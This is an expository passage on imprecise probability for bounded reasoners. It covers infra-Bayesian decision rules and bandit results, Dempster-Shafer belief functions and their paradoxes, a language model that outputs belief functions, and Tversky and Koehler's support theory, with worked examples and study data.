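In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision for agents in this position. In the theory's simplest form, each hypothesis is a credal set that fixes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. The technician might have the hypothesis "a device that passes the power test will run all day with probability 0.9" and no view about causes. A device with a corroded connector can satisfy that hypothesis even if the technician has never thought of connectors.

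The agent gives each hypothesis a prior weight, as a Bayesian would. To value a policy (a full plan of what to do after each possible observation), it finds the policy's worst-case expected value within each set and then averages these worst cases:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_i w_i \min_{p \in C_i} \mathbb{E}_p[U(\pi)].$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of hypothesis $i$, $C_i$ is its set of distributions, and $U(\pi)$ is the utility of following policy $\pi$. The agent picks the policy with the highest $V$. If every $C_i$ contains just one distribution, $V$ is the ordinary Bayesian expected value.

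Kosoy's standard example, which she gave in an interview with the podcast AXRP, is an infinite sequence of bits. Every bit in an even position is 0, and the agent cannot predict the bits in odd positions. The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all distributions that assign probability 1 to every even-position bit being 0.

Suppose the agent can bet 1 at even odds on each bit or decline. With only this hypothesis, it bets on 0 in every even place and wins. It declines in the odd places because the worst case for either bet is a certain loss. Over 200 places it earns 100.

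A Bayesian who knows the rule for the even places but treats the odd ones as tosses of a biased coin also earns 100 from the even places. But if the odd bits alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, Laplace's rule gives 1 a probability of exactly one half before each 1 and more than one half before each 0. The Bayesian therefore loses the bet before each 0 and finishes with 50. A cleverer Bayesian would spot the alternation, but some other sequence would defeat that Bayesian in the same way.

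Kosoy objects that if a Bayesian puts a prior over everything the odd bits might do, that prior averages out to a single distribution, which assigns definite probabilities to those bits. She adds that an agent can only use a distribution it can compute. She describes Bayesians as having a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple, because all their hypotheses are.

Declining every odd bet would be a poor policy if the odd bits were all 1, since the Bayesian would then earn 199 and the cautious agent only 100. The prior over sets helps here. Suppose the agent gives weight w to a second hypothesis, on which the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are 1, and weight 1 − w to the open hypothesis. A policy of betting on 1 in odd places until the first loss and then stopping gains 100 from the odd places on the second hypothesis and loses at most 1 on the open one. It beats declining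 whenever 100w exceeds 1 − w, so a weight of 1 per cent is enough.

The realizability assumption is weaker here, but it still requires the true world to lie inside one of the sets. If the true world lies outside all of them, the agent has no guarantee.

### Staying with the plan after learning

Updating every distribution in a credal set by Bayes' rule can make an agent abandon its own plan, as in the example of the two linked coins. Kosoy and Appel's update rule prevents this by attaching two numbers to each distribution.

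One number is a scale, which records how probable the distribution made the evidence so far. The other is an offset, which records the expected value that the plan would have earned on branches that the evidence has now ruled out. In the notation of Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a distribution μ with scale λ and offset b gives a payoff f the value

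$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b.$$

When the agent observes an event L, it keeps only the part of μ inside L and adds to b the value λμ((1 − L)f), which is what it would have got from f outside L. It then rescales the result, which doesn't change how it ranks its options.

In the coin example, the agent chooses between a bet that pays 100 if the first coin landed heads and a certain 45. The probability m that the coins match can be anything from 0 to 1. The best plan is to take the bet whatever the second coin shows, because this is worth 50 for every m. If the second coin lands heads, the scale is 0.5 for every m, and the offset is 50(1 − m), the value of the bet on the branch where the second coin lands tails.

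| Probability that the coins match | Offset | Value of the bet | Value of the certain 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 + 50 = 50 | 22.5 + 50 = 72.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 + 25 = 50 | 22.5 + 25 = 47.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 + 0 = 50 | 22.5 + 0 = 22.5 |
| Worst case | | 50 | 22.5 |

The agent still takes the bet, and it has no reason to avoid looking at the second coin.

One can ask why the agent should care about a branch it now knows did not happen. Proponents answer that the same question arises for Bayes' rule, which also ties later beliefs to earlier ones. They add that learning guarantees are defined relative to the agent's starting point, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with that starting point.

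The rule has a drawback as a theory of belief, because the offset depends on the agent's goals and plan. Two agents with the same starting set and the same evidence can end up in different states because they want different things. The rule also does not prevent belief inertia. A technician whose only hypothesis leaves the probability of cause A completely open will still refuse an even bet on A after any number of voltage readings.

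### What is proved for bandits

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options, or arms, whose rewards the agent can learn only by trying them. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) gives each arm a fixed but unknown credal set of outcome distributions. On each round the agent picks an arm, and then an adversary, who can use the whole history, picks any distribution from that arm's set. The adversary represents whatever the agent cannot predict.

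In one of her examples, an agent sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a steady expected number of leisure trips, but they divide them between the beach and the cinema according to the weather, the films showing and the lights. The agent can learn the expected total number of trips, but not how residents will divide them between the two places.

Regret here is the highest total expected reward over N rounds that an agent could guarantee if it knew all the credal sets, minus the total the algorithm earns against the least favourable adversary. This standard is modest, because an agent can have no regret and still earn much less than it could have if it had foreseen the adversary's moves.

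Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the outcomes so far. It adopts the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays the arm that is best under that hypothesis until it can cut the set substantially, then repeats. The agent is optimistic in choosing a hypothesis but assumes the worst about whatever that hypothesis doesn't specify.

She proves that its expected regret grows at most like $\sqrt{N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore tends to zero, and the bound on it falls about tenfold between ten thousand rounds and a million. Regret grows only like $\log N$ under a further condition on overoptimistic hypotheses. Whenever one would lead the agent to a worse arm, the average outcomes it allows for that arm must be at least some fixed distance from those the true hypothesis allows.

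These results need strong conditions. Each credal set must contain exactly the distributions whose average outcome satisfies certain linear equations, such as "the expected number of leisure trips is 0.6". Those equations must depend linearly on a finite list of parameters. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome and must not change too sharply as the outcome varies.

The restriction to equations matters because Kosoy shows that regret can grow as fast as $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, where D is the dimension of the problem, for families of hypotheses that come arbitrarily close to inequalities ("at least 0.6"). With D = 21 that is $N^{0.9}$, so the agent would hardly seem to learn. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the analysis beyond linear bandits.

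### The first experiments

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent. As a check, they gave it a single distribution instead of a set, and its choices matched those of a Bayesian agent exactly on four two-armed bandits.

They then tested it on two arms whose chances of paying 1 could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its regret against the best choice is at most 0.3 a round, while an agent that always pulls the first arm can lose 0.5 a round. The Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme pair of chances, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also choose the second arm. The experiment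 therefore shows only that a Bayesian's choice depends on its prior, which is not enough to show that sensible Bayesians do badly.

A more informative task included a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the arm that gave rewards more often also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent left the probability of the world being risky unspecified, but it used an ordinary prior for which arm gave rewards more often. The comparison agents were Bayesian and either chose greedily or used Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random according to current credences and acting as if it were true.

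| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
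| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided disaster without needing a good prior, but as a result it had high regret when the world was safe. Each pull of the worse arm there adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 means it pulled the worse arm 99 times.

The Bayesian agents failed only with a badly wrong prior. The reported regrets imply that a pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average, so a greedy Bayesian who knew which arm gave the higher reward would avoid that arm once its credence in a risky world passed 4 per cent. The true world was also always among the Bayesians' hypotheses, so this task tests the effect of a bad prior rather than a failure of realizability.

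The last task was Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted the agent's choice. The agent can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box containing 1. The closed box contains 10 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the closed box is the better policy when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.55, and the agent switched to it at that point. But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to consider.

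To handle predictors that the agent cannot model, the general theory uses a hypothesis that leaves the prediction open but assigns infinite value to any history in which the prediction is false. A false prediction can then never be the worst case, so the agent plans as if the predictor will be right. Kosoy told AXRP that the method fails in some versions of the problem, where the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises.

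All these tasks were small. The program handles only finitely many outcomes, a few hypotheses, and choices that do not change the state of the world. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret also grew in proportion to the number of rounds, unlike the regret in Kosoy's theorem.

### Is the worst case the right case?

The trap task supports the most obvious objection to infra-Bayesianism, that planning for the worst wastes good opportunities. A person who always planned for the worst would constantly worry about having a stroke or being hit by a meteor.

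Proponents reply that the agent considers the worst case only within each hypothesis, and still weighs the hypotheses against each other. Suppose it gives a weight of 5 per cent to the hypothesis that anything may happen, including a fatal meteor strike. The worst case under that hypothesis is the same whatever the agent does, so it adds the same amount to the value of every policy and does not affect which one the agent chooses.

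This reply handles the meteor example, but not every case. If a burdensome precaution would limit the damage from an unknown threat, the hypothesis affects the choice, and the agent may take the precaution. Whether that is excessive depends on the agent's prior weights, as it would for a Bayesian. The reply does not help at all in the trap task, because the safe and risky worlds were both ordinary probability models, and an agent that put weights on them would be a Bayesian.

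Proponents use the worst case rather than a milder rule because, if the true world lies in the set, the agent's expected reward is guaranteed to be at least the worst-case value. A rule that averages over the set or uses its best case gives no such guarantee.

That guarantee depends on the choice of set, and critics ask what fact about the world determines which set an agent should use. One answer proponents give is to start with detailed hypotheses that would take too much computation to use, and replace each with a set that contains it and takes less computation. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) argues that a learner can instead infer a credal set from several training sets drawn under different conditions, and proves error bounds both with and without realizability. This works best when future conditions resemble the range already seen. Both methods still involve a trade-off, because a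 wider set is more likely to contain the truth but guarantees less.

Computation is a more serious problem for a theory meant for bounded agents. Kosoy's regret bounds are stated in rounds of experience and do not include the computing time needed to find the most optimistic hypothesis and its best arm. Aryal and colleagues keep their agent manageable by storing only the corner points of each set, and updating does not increase the number of these points, but they leave large hypothesis spaces and continuous states to future work. Kosoy told AXRP that a logic built from these sets might be easier to compute with than classical logic under some assumptions, though she had not proved this.

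Infra-Bayesianism is a proposal for how to design a bounded agent. No deployed AI system is known to reason this way.

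## Belief functions: evidence assigned to sets of possibilities

Dempster-Shafer theory starts from the evidence, rather than from probability distributions as a credal set does, and records how much of it supports each set of possibilities. Suppose the broken device's warning light blinked in an unclear pattern as it failed. From experience, the technician thinks the pattern means "the cause is A" with probability 0.4 and "the cause is not A" with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.3 is the probability that the light was faulty and the pattern means nothing. This evidence assigns 0.3 to the set "B or C", but the technician has no reason to divide that 0.3 between B and C in any particular way.

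Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to belief functions*, traces the theory to a 1967 paper by the statistician Arthur Dempster and a 1976 book by Glenn Shafer. Its basic object is a mass function m, which puts weights on sets of possibilities. The weights are never negative, they sum to 1, and the empty set gets none. The belief in an event E is the total mass of the sets that lie wholly inside E, and its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that overlap E:

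$$\text{Bel}(E) = \sum_{S \subseteq E} m(S), \qquad \text{Pl}(E) = \sum_{S \cap E \neq \emptyset} m(S) = 1 - \text{Bel}(\text{not } E).$$

The technician's masses are 0.4 on A, 0.3 on "B or C" and 0.3 on "A, B or C".

| Event | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 |
| A or B | 0.4 | 1 |
| A or C | 0.4 | 1 |
| B or C (not A) | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The beliefs in A and not-A sum to only 0.7, because the other 0.3 of the evidence supports neither. "B or C" has a belief of 0.3 even though B and C each have 0. If all the mass lay on single causes, belief and plausibility would be equal and would form an ordinary additive probability.

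### Which lower probabilities are belief functions

Dividing each mass among the members of its set produces a probability distribution. The distributions from all possible divisions form a credal set, and the belief in an event is its lower probability in that set. For example, the probability of A ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, depending on how much of the 0.3 assigned to "A, B or C" goes to A.

The converse fails, and Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, gives an example that he credits to Norman Dalkey. Suppose the technician knows only that no cause has a probability above 0.5. Each cause then has a lower probability of 0. Each pair has a lower probability of 0.5, because the cause left out has a probability of at most 0.5. To match these bounds, a mass function would need 0 on each single cause and 0.5 on each of the three pairs. Those masses add up to 1.5, so the whole set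 would need a mass of −0.5 to bring the total to 1, but masses cannot be negative by definition.

The two linked coins, each known to be fair, are another case. Each of the four joint outcomes has a lower probability of 0, but "the first coin lands heads" and three similar events would each have to be assigned 0.5, for a total of 2. Pearl thinks this kind of partial knowledge is common, because people often learn about events one at a time before asking how they are related.

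Even when a belief function matches the bounds, it can lose information about how the probabilities are related, just as intervals do. Fagin and Halpern (1990) conclude in *A new approach to updating beliefs* that belief functions can be easier to compute with than whole sets of distributions, but that they lose some of this information.

### Dempster's rule of combination

Suppose a colleague inspects the device and says the cause is B. The technician has found such colleagues reliable half the time. An unreliable colleague may still be right by accident, so the technician assigns a mass of 0.5 to B, 0.5 to "A, B or C", and none to "not B".

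Dempster's rule pairs each set from one source with each set from the other, multiplies their masses, and assigns the product to the set of possibilities they share.

| | Colleague reliable: B (0.5) | Colleague unreliable: no information (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Light means A (0.4) | contradiction: 0.20 | A: 0.20 |
| Light means B or C (0.3) | B: 0.15 | B or C: 0.15 |
| Light means nothing (0.3) | B: 0.15 | A, B or C: 0.15 |

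The light cannot mean A if the colleague is reliable, so the rule discards that 0.20 and divides the remaining masses by 0.8. The new masses are 0.25 on A, 0.375 on B, and 0.1875 each on "B or C" and "A, B or C". Belief in A falls from 0.4 to 0.25, and belief in B rises from 0 to 0.375. Combining several sources in a different order gives the same result.

Multiplying the masses makes sense only if the sources are independent. Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), requires that the two sources' reliabilities be independent of each other and that nothing systematically bias how their messages interact. If the colleague had looked at the same warning light, the rule would count one piece of evidence twice.

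### Two doctors who contradict each other

In 1984 Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, published the best-known objection to the rule. One doctor gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour. A second doctor gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) calculates that contradictory pairs of diagnoses receive 0.9999 of the combined mass. The rule discards them, leaving only the pair in which both doctors diagnose a tumour, with a mass of 0.0001. Dividing 0.0001 by itself gives 1, so the rule makes the tumour certain although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

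The same thing can happen without belief functions. Each doctor's masses lie on single diseases, so they are ordinary probabilities. A Bayesian who began with equal credence in the three diseases and treated the opinions as independent evidence would multiply the same numbers. Only the tumour remains in either case because the first doctor gives concussion no plausibility and the second gives meningitis none.

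A common reply is to discount each source for possible unreliability before combining them. In Martin (2010), *Theory of belief functions*, this means multiplying a source's masses by its reliability and assigning the remainder to the whole set. This removes the paradox even if each doctor is 99 per cent reliable, since belief in the tumour drops from 1 to about 0.015, while meningitis and concussion get about 0.49 each.

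Some critics think this reply evades the problem. *DSmT*, a paper on a rival theory, objects that Rolf Haenni's 2005 defence of Dempster's rule solves a modified example and leaves the original open. But the numbers in the original example imply that neither doctor could be wrong to rule out a disease, and if that were true, a tumour would be the only diagnosis left. The rule's answer follows from its assumptions, but those assumptions are bad for real doctors.

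A source can lose all influence even when conflict is small, as *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) shows with another pair of doctors. In a case of this type, one doctor puts 0.6 on meningitis and 0.4 on "meningitis or concussion", while the other puts 0.7 on a tumour and 0.3 on all three diseases. Dempster's rule returns the first doctor's masses unchanged, whether the second doctor puts 0.7 or 0.07 on the tumour. Again, the first doctor has given the tumour zero plausibility, and no later evidence can restore it. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting sources before combining them cannot fix every such problem. It would fix this one, but only if the reasoner already knows how far to trust each source.

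Other rules treat the contradictory mass differently:

- The unnormalised rule, which *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) describes, leaves that mass on the empty set. In Zadeh's example it would leave 0.9999 there, a clear warning that a source is wrong or that the true disease is missing from the list.
- PCR5, which *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* recommends, returns each piece of conflict to the sets that produced it, in proportion to their masses. It gives meningitis and concussion almost 0.5 each. Unlike Dempster's rule, its answer can depend on the order in which the reasoner combines three or more sources.
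- The disjunctive rule assumes only that at least one source is right. It puts 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion" and gives the tumour a plausibility of about 0.02. The dst R package's *Zadeh Example* gets the same results from Dempster's rule by adding the doctors' reliability to the model.

For a bounded reasoner, the warning from the unnormalised rule may be the most useful of these, because it can reveal that a hypothesis is missing, though not which one.

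### Two ways to learn that a cause is ruled out

Suppose the technician has only the warning light as evidence and then learns for certain that the cause is not C. Dempster's rule treats this as a new source with a mass of 1 on "A or B". The 0.3 on "B or C" moves to B, and the 0.3 on "A, B or C" moves to "A or B". The belief in A stays at 0.4, and the plausibility of A stays at 0.7.

Updating every distribution in the corresponding credal set gives a different answer. One member of that set gives A 0.7 and C 0.3, so after ruling out C it gives A a probability of 1. Another gives A 0.4 and B 0.6, and it does not change. The interval for A is therefore from 0.4 to 1. Fagin and Halpern give a general formula for the lower end,

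$$\text{Bel}(E \mid F) = \frac{\text{Bel}(E \text{ and } F)}{\text{Bel}(E \text{ and } F) + \text{Pl}(\text{not } E \text{ and } F)},$$

and prove that the result is always another belief function. Dempster's interval is never wider than this one.

The right method depends on what the masses mean. If 0.3 is the probability that the light was signalling "B or C", then once C is ruled out that signal implies B, and Dempster's answer is correct. If instead 30 per cent of such devices fail from B or C in unknown proportions, all of those failures might come from C, so the technician should update every distribution.

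The three prisoners puzzle shows how much this can matter. A governor picks one of three prisoners, a, b and c, at random for a pardon. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the jailer truthfully names b. If a is pardoned, the jailer could have named either b or c, and nobody knows how the jailer would choose. Depending on that choice, a's chance of a pardon is now anywhere from 0 to 1/2, and it stays at 1/3 if the jailer would choose at random. Dempster's rule gives 1/2. Fagin and Halpern explain that the rule in effect assumes that the jailer names b whenever possible.

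Prisoner a's belief in a pardon rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the jailer says, because the rule would also give 1/2 if the jailer named c. Pearl argues that a reasoner who acted on such beliefs would pay for useless information. Shafer replies that the rule does not apply, because the jailer never names a and so selects the information in a biased way. A Bayesian who conditioned only on "b will be executed" would make the same mistake. Shafer also notes, following Nic Wilson, that updating sets of distributions has a similar defect. With that method, the lower probability of a pardon falls from 1/3 to 0 whichever name the jailer gives.

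### Belief as the probability of a proof

Pearl interpreted the belief in a statement as the probability that the evidence proves it, which explains much of this behaviour. In the warning-light example, the evidence proves A with probability 0.4, disproves it with probability 0.3, and does neither with probability 0.3. The evidence can also prove "B or C" without proving either one, which is why the belief in "B or C" can be greater than the sum of the beliefs in B and in C.

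Sometimes this is the probability a person wants. Pearl's 1999 note *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions* gives the example of a school timetable. One teacher has an 80 per cent chance of being unable to work on Mondays and Thursdays. Another, who hates working on Tuesdays, asks how likely they are to be forced to. The answer is the probability that every workable timetable gives this teacher a Tuesday class, which is a belief. The probability that at least one does is a plausibility. The probability of actually getting a Tuesday class also depends on how the school picks among workable timetables.

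Belief functions suit a reasoner that reports only what it can establish, such as a program that labels a statement "proved", "disproved" or "undecided". If the program's evidence varies at random, its belief in the statement is the frequency of "proved", and its belief in the negation is the frequency of "disproved". Belief functions allow these two beliefs to sum to less than 1, and the difference is the frequency of "undecided".

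Shafer accepts the formal point but thinks "provability" is misleading. In his standard example, Betty says that a tree fell on his car, and 90 per cent of witnesses like her are reliable. His belief that a tree fell is therefore 0.9, but listening to such witnesses will not prove this 90 per cent of the time, because they usually talk about other things. Pearl answers in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* that the proof always depends on what Betty said. The dispute seems to be mostly about the word, since both get 0.9 by the same calculation.

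Interpreting belief in terms of proof still requires logical omniscience, because a proof counts whether or not the reasoner could find it. The technician who has not factored 10403 must still have a belief of 1 that it is not prime. Belief functions for reasoners with limited deductive ability need a narrower notion of proof.

### Why a reasoner that guesses needs something more

A technician with one spare part has to decide which component to replace, even if the evidence does not prove any of them faulty. Pearl objects that people in such cases need the probability that a component is faulty, and that the probability of proving it faulty can be a poor substitute.

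In one of his examples, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will guess which by tossing a fair coin. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is one half whichever sandwich Mary made, but his belief that he will win is 0, because neither result of the toss guarantees a win while the sandwich is unknown. If Mary told him which sandwich she had made, his belief would rise to 0.5 either way. If Paul valued the bet by his belief, he would therefore pay to learn which sandwich it was, although knowing would not improve his chances. The example involves no conflicting evidence, so changing how Dempster's rule handles contradictions would not help.

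Rules of thumb cause similar trouble. Suppose a technician believes with strength 0.9 that a device will fail if its fan is broken, and with strength 0.7 that it will fail if the fan works. The belief in failure should apparently be at least 0.7 whether or not the fan works. But if the technician encodes each rule as a mass on "if this, then failure", Dempster's rule gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, because when the state of the fan is unknown, failure can be proved only if both rules hold.

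Shafer replies that the probability people want may not exist. He has evidence about Betty's reliability but none about how often trees fall on his car, so he sees no basis for a probability that one did. That is a reason to report 0.9 as the strength of the evidence, but it does not settle how someone without further evidence should act.

A reasoner that has to guess can convert its masses into a single probability for each possibility in more than one way. The pignistic transformation, which Philippe Smets proposed for decisions, divides each mass equally among the members of its set. For the warning light, it gives 0.5 to A and 0.25 each to B and C. From the same masses, the plausibility transformation gives about 0.37, 0.32 and 0.32, because it divides each cause's plausibility by the total. Cobb and Shenoy argue that the plausibility transformation is correct. The pignistic probabilities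 also depend on how finely the reasoner lists the causes. If C were split into two kinds of fault, the probability of A would fall from 0.5 to 0.475.

### A language model that predicts belief functions

A language model must choose a next token even when several would fit. In *Random-Set Large Language Models*, Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) changed the last layer of three small models so that it predicts a belief function for the next token. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has $2^{32000}$ subsets, too many to list, so the researchers used only the single tokens and 8,000 clusters of tokens with similar embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model).

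During training, the correct belief value is 1 for every set that contains the true next token and 0 for every other set. The loss penalises errors in each value separately, using binary cross-entropy, and adds penalties for negative masses and for masses that sum to more than 1. The system calculates the mass on a cluster by subtracting the masses of the tokens inside it from the cluster's belief. It sets any remaining negative masses to zero and can put leftover mass on the whole vocabulary. The pignistic transformation then converts the masses to an ordinary probability distribution, from which the system picks the next token.

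The researchers fine-tuned standard and random-set versions in the same way and compared them on two tests. OBQA has multiple-choice science questions with a helpful fact supplied. CoQA has questions about a passage, and its score is the similarity between the model's answer and the right one.

| Model | OBQA accuracy, standard | OBQA accuracy, random-set | CoQA similarity, standard | CoQA similarity, random-set |
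|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 83.2% | 89.6% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.6% | 93.0% | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Phi-2 | 87.6% | 91.8% | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The random-set version did better every time, though Mistral's gain on OBQA was only seven questions out of 500. These results do not show that belief functions caused the improvement. Training to predict clusters may have helped the models learn which tokens are similar, and an additive model with the same extra task might have gained as much.

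Mubashar and colleagues also tested whether the gap between the upper and lower probability of the chosen token indicates ignorance. They replaced CoQA questions with questions about other passages, and OBQA answer options with random ones. In the random-set Llama2, the average gap rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on CoQA, but only from 0.00 to 0.02 on OBQA. The standard Llama2's entropy, which measures how spread out its additive distribution is, also rose, from 0.39 to 0.90 on CoQA and from 0.75 to 1.10 on OBQA. Relative to the variation between questions, the two measures separated original from altered items about equally well on CoQA, and entropy did somewhat better on OBQA.

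The training method is another reason for doubt. Mubashar and colleagues motivate the design with the sentence "Joe likes to play", which might continue with "baseball" or "basketball". If a model has no information about which sport Joe likes, it should assign a belief of 0 to each word and 1 to the pair. If it has information that Joe likes both equally, it should assign 0.5 to each word and 1 to the pair. But average cross-entropy is lowest when the value for each set equals the actual chance that the next token is in it. If half the training sentences continue with each word, the best value for each word is 0.5 in both situations.

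Those chances are additive, so a network that fitted them perfectly would put no mass on any cluster. Any mass on clusters must come from imperfect fitting or from the added penalties, so this system's non-additive output could be additive credences plus error. The mass may still be larger where the model has seen little data, which would make it a useful warning, but the loss does not guarantee this.

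## Credence that depends on how an event is described

Belief functions and credal sets both allow non-additive values, but an event's value can't depend on how it is worded. If the cause must be exactly one of A, B and C, then "B or C" and "not A" are the same event and must get the same value.

Suppose the technician answers 0.4 to "Is the cause something other than A?" and 0.5 to "Is the cause B or C?" Both questions describe the same event, since A, B and C are the only possible causes. The technician's credences are therefore description-dependent, meaning that two descriptions of one event can get different values. Adding up a reasoner's answers does not show whether its credences are description-dependent. A total of 1.15 for the three causes could come from upper probabilities, or from a reasoner who favours whichever cause the question names. Distinguishing these possibilities requires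 asking about the same event in two wordings.

### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a theory of such credences in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, a person who judges how probable a hypothesis is compares the strength of the evidence for that description, its support s, with the support for a rival description. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A rather than B is

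$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

Support can come from data, such as a homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how well a student fits the stereotype of an engineer. If the question asks about B rather than A, only the numerator changes, so the two answers sum to 1.

The theory's other assumption concerns wording. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" cover the same deaths, but the longer description names the parts. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, state the assumption for a hypothesis H with parts H₁ and H₂:

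$$s(H) \le s(H_1 \text{ or } H_2) \le s(H_1) + s(H_2).$$

The second relation was an equality in the 1994 version, but Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed it in 1997. Unpacking an event, which means naming its parts, may remind people of a possibility they had forgotten or make a familiar one more vivid.

In the device example, let the support for A, B and C be 5, 3 and 2. Suppose the technician gives a vague description such as "not A" 60 per cent of the combined support of its parts, and gives the explicit description "B or C" a support of 4.

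| Question | Support for the first answer | Support for the rival | Judged probability of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, or not A? | 5 | 3 | 0.63 |
| A, or "B or C"? | 5 | 4 | 0.56 |
| B, or not B? | 3 | 4.2 | 0.42 |
| C, or not C? | 2 | 4.8 | 0.29 |

The probability of A falls when the question names its rivals. The three causes, each judged against its own negation, sum to 1.34.

Upper probabilities can also sum to more than 1, but they cannot produce this pattern. The lower probability of A is 1 minus the upper probability of "not A", so if the upper probabilities of A and "not A" sum to 1, the lower and upper probabilities of A are equal. When that holds for all three causes, the credences are additive and must sum to exactly 1. So neither credal sets nor belief functions can represent credences that sum to 1 for an event and its negation but to more than 1 for a longer list.

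### What doctors and students did

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, looked for this pattern by giving 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford a short case about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. On the short list, "none of the above" averaged 50 per cent. On the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together averaged 69 per cent, and gastroenteritis fell from 31 per cent to 16.

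Some of the doctors may have forgotten about appendicitis, but forgetting is a much less likely explanation for the next result. Fifty-two experienced physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack, and each judged how likely one of four outcomes was.

| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this admission | 14% |
| Survives admission but dies within a year | 26% |
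| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

The averages sum to 164 per cent. In Toronto, one group of medical students gave "survive this hospitalization" a probability of 78 per cent, and another gave "die during this hospitalization" 21 per cent, for a total of 99. If people overrated whatever a question asks about, this total should also be more than 100.

Wording also affected medical recommendations. Medical students read about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. When the case ended by naming only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20 per cent recommended a brain scan, compared with 32 per cent when it also named four more serious conditions.

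Each physician in Tel Aviv judged only one outcome, so no individual contradicted themselves. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky instead asked the same people every question. They told 115 Stanford students and staff that a social science student had taken a certain course, and asked how likely each of four majors was. Only seven people gave probabilities that added up to 1 or less. The totals were higher for courses that suited all four majors, such as statistics, than for courses that suited none, such as modern physics.

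Additive probability does not allow the total to rise, because evidence that helps every hypothesis equally should change nothing. Shafer's theory of belief functions allows a rise, but only towards a maximum of 1, as Koehler and colleagues point out. They suggest that people think less about the alternatives when a hypothesis looks strong. In their model, a vague alternative to A keeps a fraction 1 − b·s(A) of the combined support of its parts, where s(A) is the support for A and b is a positive constant. With b at 0.08, supports of 5, 3 and 2 give judged probabilities that total 1.21, and doubling all three supports raises the total to 1.55.

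The finding that pairs sum to 1 may be partly due to the response scale, and people's feelings of certainty may be less balanced than the numbers they give. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* argues that a person who has to divide 100 points between two hypotheses will pay more attention to the second one than they otherwise would. The instructions in the study of majors even stated that answering 35 per cent for one major meant 65 per cent for the others.

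### When naming examples lowers the estimate

Support theory allows unpacking to raise a judgment or leave it alone, but never to lower it. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, found cases where it does. One of their questions described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves stuffed animals, and asked how likely it was that Sarah hates some types of pets. Other versions asked whether Sarah hates "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". Across all the questions, 162 students gave these averages:

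| Wording | Average judgment |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.2 |
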